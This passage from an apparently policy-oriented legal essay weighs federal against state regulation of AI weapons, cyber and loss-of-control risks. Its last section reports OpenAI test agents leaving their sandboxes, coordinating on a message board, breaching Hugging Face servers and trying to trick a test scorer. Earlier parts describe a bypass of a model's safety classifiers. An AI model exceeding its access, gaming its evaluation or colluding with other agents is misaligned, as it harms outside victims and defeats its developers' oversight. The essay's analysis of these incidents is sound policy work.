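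Congress left room for state law in the explosives law of 1970. The statute disclaims any intent "to occupy the field" and overrides a state law only if there is a "direct and positive conflict" between them. Federal and state prosecutors can also both bring charges over the same attack. After a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, federal juries convicted Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols, and Oklahoma later tried Nichols for murder under state law.

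Grouping explosives with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons makes sense for some other purposes. Emergency services train for explosions alongside chemical and radiological attacks, and the federal crime of using a weapon of mass destruction covers ordinary bombs. Neither use prevents states from acting too. But if an AI statute made explosives an exclusively federal matter, states could regulate companies that make dynamite but not companies whose AI models explain how to use it.

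The weapons clauses in the state frontier AI laws and the FRONTIER Act omit conventional explosives, so they would not apply even if a person followed a model's advice to build a truck bomb and killed far more than 50 people. Half a century of explosives law would support a state that wanted to fill this gap.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Most of these laws regulate materials, equipment or conduct. An AI model mainly supplies knowledge, so the size of the risk depends on how much an untrained person can do with better advice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial of this question, which they call the largest of its kind, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

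The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Between June and August 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no laboratory instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

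The five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus and measured RNA. The virus was a type used to deliver genes in research and is not known to cause disease. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

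| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial, three central tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters, three central tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result, three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Actual result, cell growing alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI access made no significant difference to the main result. It seemed to help most with growing cells, where participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner, although the gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA because they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

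So few people finished that little can be learned from the main comparison. If AI had doubled a participant's odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices could complete a task without AI, 14% could complete it with AI at the central estimate, and 26% at the top of the range. An increase to 26% would be a serious security concern.

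The trial also left out obstacles a real attacker would face, such as buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and no participant had to carry a single virus through the whole process. But it predates Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and an attacker could have more training than these participants. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The gap between forecast and result is a reason for legislators not to base legal duties on written tests alone. Models did well on biology benchmarks before the trial but gave novices only modest help in the lab. A duty triggered by a high benchmark score might cover models that add little practical risk, and it would give developers no reason to measure that risk.

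The trial is also some evidence against the claim that only the federal government can judge these dangers. The researchers studied a weapons-related skill without classified information and published the results. Their advisory board, which included national security experts, assessed the risks of publication and approved it. Each funder, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had a seat on that board but no authority over the trial's design. A state could pay for a similar study, though it would need the developers' help to switch off their safety classifiers.

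### Developers' thresholds

AI companies have introduced safeguards without waiting for proof that their models help attackers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the work without people if given access to laboratory equipment. Anthropic has made a similar distinction between helping people with basic technical backgrounds and helping with more advanced weapons work.

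The companies apply the lower threshold as a precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed that threshold. According to their system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, both companies took this approach in February 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the same level of safeguards as Opus 4. These system cards are evidence that the companies take the risk seriously, but they do not establish that the models would help a novice succeed.

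A common threshold would be better than letting each company choose its own, because a pathogen does the same damage whichever company's model helped to make it. Federal scientists are the obvious people to write one. They could draw on experience with the select agent list, which already requires officials to rank biological dangers, and on intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to make. But much of the underlying science is public, and the threshold could be public too. If it were, a state could require companies to say whether their models had crossed it.

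Testing AI models for nuclear risk depends much more on secret information. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it did not run these tests itself and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic does not publish the results. OpenAI's framework lists nuclear and radiological risk as a subject for research and sets no formal threshold for it.

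A company can still use some of this secret expertise without holding the secrets. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter for nuclear conversations that it had built with the agency. Federal experts supplied a list of warning signs that they could lawfully share and that no state agency could have provided. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations and trained the filter to tell dangerous ones from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In early tests the filter classified about 96% of conversations correctly.

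### What needs exclusive federal control

A few tasks have to be exclusively federal. The federal government decides which nuclear weapons information is secret and who may use it to test AI models. It also controls exports of weapons materials and hosts the international inspectors whom the Chemical Weapons Convention allows into American plants. A state that demanded the results of a secret test of a model's nuclear knowledge, or tried to decide what an inspector may see, would obstruct federal work without making its residents safer.

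Congress could protect those tasks with a short clause that bars states from requiring a developer to create, hold or disclose classified weapons information, and lets a federal certificate replace the missing evidence. An auditor in Illinois could then confirm that the federal government had tested a model for nuclear risks without learning the result. A court would probably reach the same answer under existing secrecy law, but the clause would spare companies the lawsuit.

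There are precedents for states and the federal government sharing most of the remaining work, including plant security, laboratory permits, the licensing of radioactive sources, criminal prosecution and compensation for victims. Current state frontier AI laws also fit these precedents, because requiring a published safety framework or an incident report does not change federal weapons controls.

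A supporter of exclusive control could object that a frontier model is more like a reactor than a stick of dynamite, and that states have not traditionally decided what information about pathogens it may contain. The comparison is persuasive for rules on the model itself, where Frazier's point about a single national model applies. If one state ordered developers to remove virology from their training data and another wanted it kept for vaccine research, no developer could satisfy both. Congress could reasonably reserve that decision to a federal regulator if it creates one with the power to act.

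## How federal is the risk of AI cyberattacks?

A hacking program written by an AI model can be used with only a computer, whereas a model's instructions for making a biological virus are of use only to someone with a laboratory. Some models can now also carry out much of a cyberattack themselves. The risk of AI cyberattacks changed the American debate more than any other risk in 2026, and it led the federal government to force a commercial AI model offline for the first time. Yet states deal with cyberattacks far more often than with biological or nuclear weapons, both as regulators and as victims.

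### What Mythos and Astra can do

The most informative public test of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April, is in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. The model had to take over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

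A newer version of Mythos finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation includes operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery.

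These networks were easier targets than a large bank would be. The institute gave the models network access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it was inside. Many town governments, school districts and rural hospitals have systems like that.

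OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to be a threat to stronger targets. On 1 September OpenAI placed it at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
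- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra built an attack on a well-protected browser that ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it assembled 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported.

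OpenAI judged its own model, and a company might exaggerate a model's power to impress customers. But the Critical label also slowed Astra's development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release, and the company delayed parts of Astra's training while it strengthened them.

Both sets of results are public, and neither came from an American agency. A state legislator without a security clearance can therefore learn a good deal about how well these models hack. Deciding what to do with that information is harder for any government, and in June the federal government had to improvise a response.

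### The Fable 5 order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

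At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers.

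The two sides still disagree about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass gave users a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who denies any refusal and says that officials gave no details in their first call.

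Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in Amazon's report as well short of the cutting edge. If that is right, the order removed a product from the market over abilities that attackers could get elsewhere.

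### Was using Fable an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, takes effect at once and requires no public notice. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation meant to keep American products from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says no one had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

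Both powers apply only if something is exported, and a Fable user receives answers but not the model. The department said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and businesses relied on those opinions. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

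Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that enough access to a model can give away some of what it has learned. This can happen through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the essay also draws a comparison that seems to favour Anthropic. It points out that export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as an export, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

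The order met opposition. On 18 June four House members from both parties, including Obernolte, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether the department had followed the notice process in the 2018 act. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back, but set no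 criteria and offered no hearing or appeal.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and needed no review by other agencies. He also warned that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they do not cooperate with the voluntary testing programme (S&P Global, 2026).

### What defenders and critics said

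Computer security professionals were among the order's strongest opponents. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Nearly 150 security leaders signed his open letter against the order. They mainly argued that adversaries were advancing quickly and would keep using whatever tools they had, while defenders would obey the rules and lose theirs.

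Others doubted that export law could do this at all. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints, and that officials track controlled goods by serial number. Fortune (2026) describes the American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which the cryptographer Adam Back mocked by printing three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

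The fix also made work harder for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it stops harmless requests during ordinary coding more often than before. A request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person intends to repair the flaw or exploit it. OpenAI expected similar trouble with Astra and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers.

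The episode is mixed evidence for federal control. No state could have made a company withdraw a model worldwide within hours, and that speed would have mattered if Fable had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed. But export law made the order restrict access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will commit a cybercrime. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the order would have cut off the security team at a Canadian hospital but not an American criminal.

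Rozenshtein, like Bullock, concludes that Congress should write a proper framework. Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process. The FRONTIER Act would create one version of this power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". However, the states caused none of the trouble in June. California's SB 53, the only state frontier AI law in force, did not delay the order. The case for a better federal power is therefore strong, but it does not depend on preempting state law.

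### What states already do about cyberattacks

Every state has a computer crime law, and California's allows both criminal charges and lawsuits by victims. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers much of the same conduct without displacing the state laws. Federal prosecutors usually take cases against foreign hackers, while a local prosecutor may charge a former employee who wipes a company's files.

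States also decide when companies must tell people that their personal data was stolen. California's law, the first of its kind, took effect in 2003, and by 2018 all 50 states had one. Their deadlines and definitions differ, so a company with customers across the country has to check many of them after a single breach. For about two decades, Congress has considered replacing these laws with one national rule, but it has not done so.

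The federal government and the states share responsibility for securing essential services. Mandatory federal security standards cover the high-voltage electricity grid. State commissions oversee most of the companies that deliver power to homes, and the commissions decide whether customers will pay for better security. Federal health privacy law sets a minimum and lets states go further. In 2024 New York adopted rules that require hospitals to run a cybersecurity programme and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

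Water systems show how little protection a federal claim to authority can provide on its own. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, an appeals court put the requirement on hold, and the agency withdrew it that October. The next month, hackers linked to Iran took over a control device at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and workers switched to manual operation. The attack was a national security matter because a hostile foreign government was probably involved, but the target was a local utility.

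State and city governments are targets too. In July 2025 Minnesota's governor sent National Guard cyber specialists to help St. Paul after an attack on the city's systems. A month later, a ransomware attack closed state offices in Nevada. States that have to recover from such attacks have good reason to regulate the security of their own systems, whether or not the attacker used AI.

An AI statute that made cybersecurity as a whole federal would conflict with all of this. Congress would do better to treat four subjects of regulation separately.

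| Object | Example of a rule | Who sets the rules now |
|---|---|---|
| A model's offensive capability | Only approved defenders may use a model to write attack code | Mostly developers, under federal pressure |
| The security of model weights | A laboratory must encrypt its weights and report any theft | Mostly developers, with some state disclosure duties |
| The security of organisations that use AI | A hospital must limit which systems its AI agents can reach | States and federal agencies, depending on the sector |
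| Liability after an attack | Injured patients may sue the hospital or the developer | Mostly state legislatures and courts |

### Offensive capability

The case for federal regulation is strongest for rules on who may use a model's hacking abilities. The same abilities serve attackers and defenders, and defenders in different states depend on one another. Suppose a hospital in Ohio runs software from a company in Washington, and that software uses free code that volunteers in Texas and Germany maintain. If a model finds a flaw in the free code, the volunteers need the model to write a fix, the company needs it to test the fix, and the hospital needs it to check whether anyone has already broken in.

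If Texas let only licensed professionals use the model for this work and Washington State banned it from writing attack code even for tests, the repair could stall, leaving hospitals in all 50 states exposed. Developers might find it easier to check a user's location than their nationality, but a model often runs inside other products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for coding tools and automated systems that passed requests to Fable indirectly. Following 50 different access rules in every such product would be very difficult, so a developer might apply the strictest one everywhere.

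This is a persuasive argument for making access rules exclusively federal, but the federal rule may still be a bad one. The Fable order, for example, took a tool away from defenders everywhere at once. Congress should therefore require the government to consider defenders' needs before it restricts a model, and to give the developer a quick way to challenge the decision.

The argument also applies only to future state laws, because California, New York and Illinois do not currently restrict who may use a model. It does not apply to disclosure requirements. A state that required OpenAI to publish Astra's cyber classification would not keep anyone from patching software, and developers could redact details that would help attackers. Congress and the states can therefore both require disclosure. The states have so far used little of their power, because their definition of catastrophic risk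 leaves out most hacking that a person directs. If Congress barred them from closing that gap, it would need to close it itself.

### Model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. A theft of Mythos's or Astra's weights could therefore make every rule about access to that model ineffective. Foreign intelligence services are the most capable thieves, and the FBI and NSA know far more about their methods than any state government does. Federal agencies should therefore set the main security standard and lead investigations of break-ins.

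Export law also fits model weights better than access to a model. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration placed some weights under export control in January 2025, but the Trump administration did not enforce the rule. But Rozenshtein warns that strict controls on weights could keep a laboratory's foreign researchers away from the model they are supposed to make safer.

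The security case supports shared federal and state power over model weights, with a federal minimum. A state that required stronger encryption would make theft harder, and a developer that met the stricter rule would normally meet the federal one too. A state could demand a technical measure that federal experts had rejected for secret reasons, but ordinary conflict preemption could resolve that conflict. States can also prosecute the theft of trade secrets, which may help when the thief is an employee rather than a spy.

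Reporting is a more urgent problem. The three state laws require a report of stolen model weights only if someone is injured, a gap the FRONTIER Act would close. Federal officials need the report first, while the intruder may still be inside the network. The state could receive a copy later without harming the investigation.

### Organisations that use AI

Exclusive federal regulation makes the least sense for the hospitals, utilities and public agencies that use AI. States already license or run many of them, inspect them and pay for part of their security. When a hospital gives an AI agent access to patient records, the risk depends on the hospital's own network, staff and backups. Federal regulators cannot tell from testing the model whether the hospital still has an old server connected to its network.

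States should have the main responsibility here, except where federal regulators already oversee a connected national system such as the high-voltage grid. Technical standards can still be national. According to Crowell & Moring, the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for organisations that use AI agents. A state could require its hospitals to follow those standards and would not have to write its own.

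States do not need uniform rules for installing patches. Once a patch exists, New York can give its hospitals two days to install it while Ohio gives its hospitals a week, and neither deadline stops the other state from setting its own. A state could set a deadline so short that hospitals have to install an untested patch, but the damage would mostly stay in that state.

### Liability after an attack

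After a serious attack, the victims often cannot identify the hacker or take them to court. They may instead sue a hospital that ignored a warning, a company that sold faulty software or, increasingly, the developer of the AI model. State negligence law governs most of these claims. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue hackers, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design, so state law governs those claims unless another federal statute applies.

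The security argument for changing this is that lawsuits can limit access to AI models, as access rules do. A developer that fears a large verdict in one state may make its model refuse more security work in every state, and defenders would again lose a useful tool. The concern is reasonable, but courts already weigh a product's benefits when they decide whether a company was careless. A complete federal bar on such lawsuits would also leave victims without compensation if the hospital were bankrupt and the hacker lived abroad.

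State law should therefore remain the main source of liability, but Congress could add a federal right to sue. Two bills in the current Congress would create federal claims against developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. They are the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act.

When federal officials order a developer to keep a model running in an emergency, federal law needs to override any state liability for obeying. Congress could provide a defence for harm that results directly from such an order, as long as the developer had told the officials everything it knew about the risk.

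## How federal is the risk of losing control of an AI system?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test, although nobody had asked them to. This kind of loss of control is the hardest risk to place in the proposed federal domain because it can happen without a foreign enemy, a weapon or classified information.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The victim, Hugging Face, is a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software to find a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had run the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal service that supplied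 software packages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack back to May, when agents in training began to misuse that service:

- **12 May:** an agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file.
- **26 May:** an agent used the service to reach the internet.
- **26 June:** agents gained administrator access to the service.
- **4 July:** heavy agent activity crashed it. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests.
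- **8 July:** an agent set up a message board on the rebuilt service.
- **10 July:** an agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet.
- **11 July:** agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers, and they eventually reached dozens of them.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm.

By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own and made it public. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the managers who handled the July crash did not realize what the agents had been doing.

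METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarizes their findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could trick it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI was using a simpler scorer than the one the agents had read about.

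If loss of control means that a system acts outside its developer's authority and the developer cannot promptly stop it, this attack qualifies. OpenAI was able to shut down the test runs once it understood what was happening, but it took more than a week to notice. The attack was almost certainly the escape that Rep. Houchin described when the FRONTIER Act was introduced.

### Where the incidents happened and who could investigate

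*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The count comes from the company, and not all of the incidents were necessarily cyberattacks. In one case from June, OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to the state's complaint. *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (CBS News) reports that agents also interacted unexpectedly with websites of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

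Companies other than OpenAI have also been affected. Anthropic's Claude models breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout.

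| | Hugging Face | Australian government websites | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, San Francisco | OpenAI, San Francisco | Anthropic, San Francisco |
| Machines | OpenAI's research systems, an application on another cloud platform, Hugging Face servers in four regions | OpenAI's systems and the government sites | Anthropic's test systems and outside computers |
| Victims | Hugging Face, New York, and the owners of accounts on four other services | Australian government | Three outside organisations |
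| Power to investigate | Attorneys general of California and other states, FTC, police | Australian authorities, California's attorney general | FTC, California's attorney general |

California's power to act comes mainly from the developers being based there, since most of the known victims were elsewhere. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, served a subpoena a few weeks later and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Iowa's attorney general is leading a group of 15 states, including Alabama, Texas and Utah, that wants information about the attack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The FTC is investigating the whole industry. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

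None of this required secret knowledge. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, and the two groups published their findings within weeks. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded some of the questions a regulator would ask first, such as whether the company's safeguards were adequate. A state can use a subpoena to ask those questions, although Bonta's office says OpenAI has yet to answer many of them.

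Relying on California has a drawback because the state has a financial interest in its AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI investment has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a projected surplus, and half of that investment is linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. California sued OpenAI anyway, but a future attorney general might be more reluctant. That is a good reason for the federal government and other states to keep their own powers to investigate.

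### What counts as loss of control

Official definitions cover different combinations of four things: escape from human oversight, unauthorized action, resistance to shutdown, and uncontrolled self-improvement.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote for policymakers, has one of the narrowest definitions of loss of control. It uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face attack falls short of that, since OpenAI ended the test runs and locked away the model's weights. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, scientists consider autonomous systems particularly risky because people have difficulty intervening to limit the damage. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources'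 *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), so neither side can claim it as support for federal or state control.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-improvement as one possible source of that risk.

The broadest definition is in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

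1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
3. changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorization
4. operates beyond its intended scope
5. pursues goals that people did not intend
6. subverts oversight or shutdown
7. otherwise behaves so unpredictably that it is "harmful to humanity".

Only the seventh mentions harm. The bill has a separate term, "scheming behavior", for when an AI system deceives the people in charge of it, for instance by hiding what it can do.

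The FRONTIER Act counts a model's evasion of control as a catastrophic risk only if mass harm could follow, but it requires reporting of any "loss of control," a term it does not define.

| Definition | Escape from oversight | Unauthorized action | Resistance to shutdown | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | If there is no clear way to regain control | Not by itself | If there is no clear way to regain control | Not by itself |
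| EU code of practice | Yes | Not by itself | Yes | As a possible cause |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the system changes its safety limits without permission |
| FRONTIER Act, control clause on catastrophic risk | If mass harm could follow | Not by itself | Probably, if mass harm could follow | Not by itself |

### The case for a security risk

Supporters of federal control can point to the speed of the July attack. Greenblatt reports that agents found a general way to cheat on the test within hours of the first message on the board. Within hours of one agent designing a malicious upload to Hugging Face, hundreds were using it to take data and seek deeper access. No state or federal agency could have organized a response in that time. But if agents like these had copied themselves to rented computers in several states, a single federal order to the cloud companies would have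 worked better than separate requests from each state.

The attack also spread through companies that had nothing to do with the test. One agent took over an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base for later attacks. Agents relayed their traffic through an account on another service and stored data in a third party's account. California could order OpenAI to stop a test, but it would have much less power over a cloud provider with no connection to the state.

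The argument from severity depends more on forecasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades incidents by seriousness. At Level 5, control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm to people, the economy and national security. The July attack caused limited financial loss and no physical injury. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Agents with those abilities could do far more harm inside a power company's network.

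Foreign governments could make such an incident more dangerous. OpenAI found that its agents did not always distrust goals they received from other agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An intelligence service that found a similar message board might pose as an agent and give the others orders. This danger is hypothetical, but the FBI and the National Security Agency are much better placed than a state attorney general to look for it.

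An escaped agent could also cause a diplomatic incident. Australia is a close ally, but a hostile government that found an American AI system in its files might assume that the US government had sent it. A state governor could not credibly deny that on the country's behalf.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the federal government "will often be the central actor" when loss of control creates serious risks, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. They also note that the European Union's AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements, and signing one is another task for a national government. But they want states to collect information and share more of it. They criticize some state laws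 for restricting what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal AI use, since a warning kept in one state office is of little use to the country.

These points support a federal power to act in an emergency, federal responsibility for dealing with other governments, and mandatory reporting to the federal government, but they are not a reason for California to stop regulating how a San Francisco company contains its tests.

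### The product-safety objection

The main argument against treating loss of control as a national security matter is that it resembles ordinary corporate carelessness. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* takes this view. It rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

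The suit relies on two California laws that were not written for AI. One prohibits unfair business practices, and the other prohibits public nuisances, meaning activities that endanger a whole community. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would matter little to OpenAI unless the court found a huge number of violations. More importantly, the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

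Other states use similar language. In a letter quoted by City & State Pennsylvania (2026), a coalition of attorneys general blames OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" and cites consumer protection and privacy law. Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June for negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land (2026).

Under negligence law, the central issue would be whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger and taken precautions. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was hard to imagine OpenAI had expected its agents to escape. Evidence published in August weakens that defence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.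 CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued goals their developers did not intend) as of security. After July, no large developer could plausibly claim that such an escape was unforeseeable.

The comparison with product safety has limits. Product liability law usually deals with goods a company sells, but the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. (The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" it.) Negligence and nuisance fit better because neither requires a sale. But both usually work too slowly to stop an attack that lasts two and a half days, and no company could compensate everyone after a true catastrophe.

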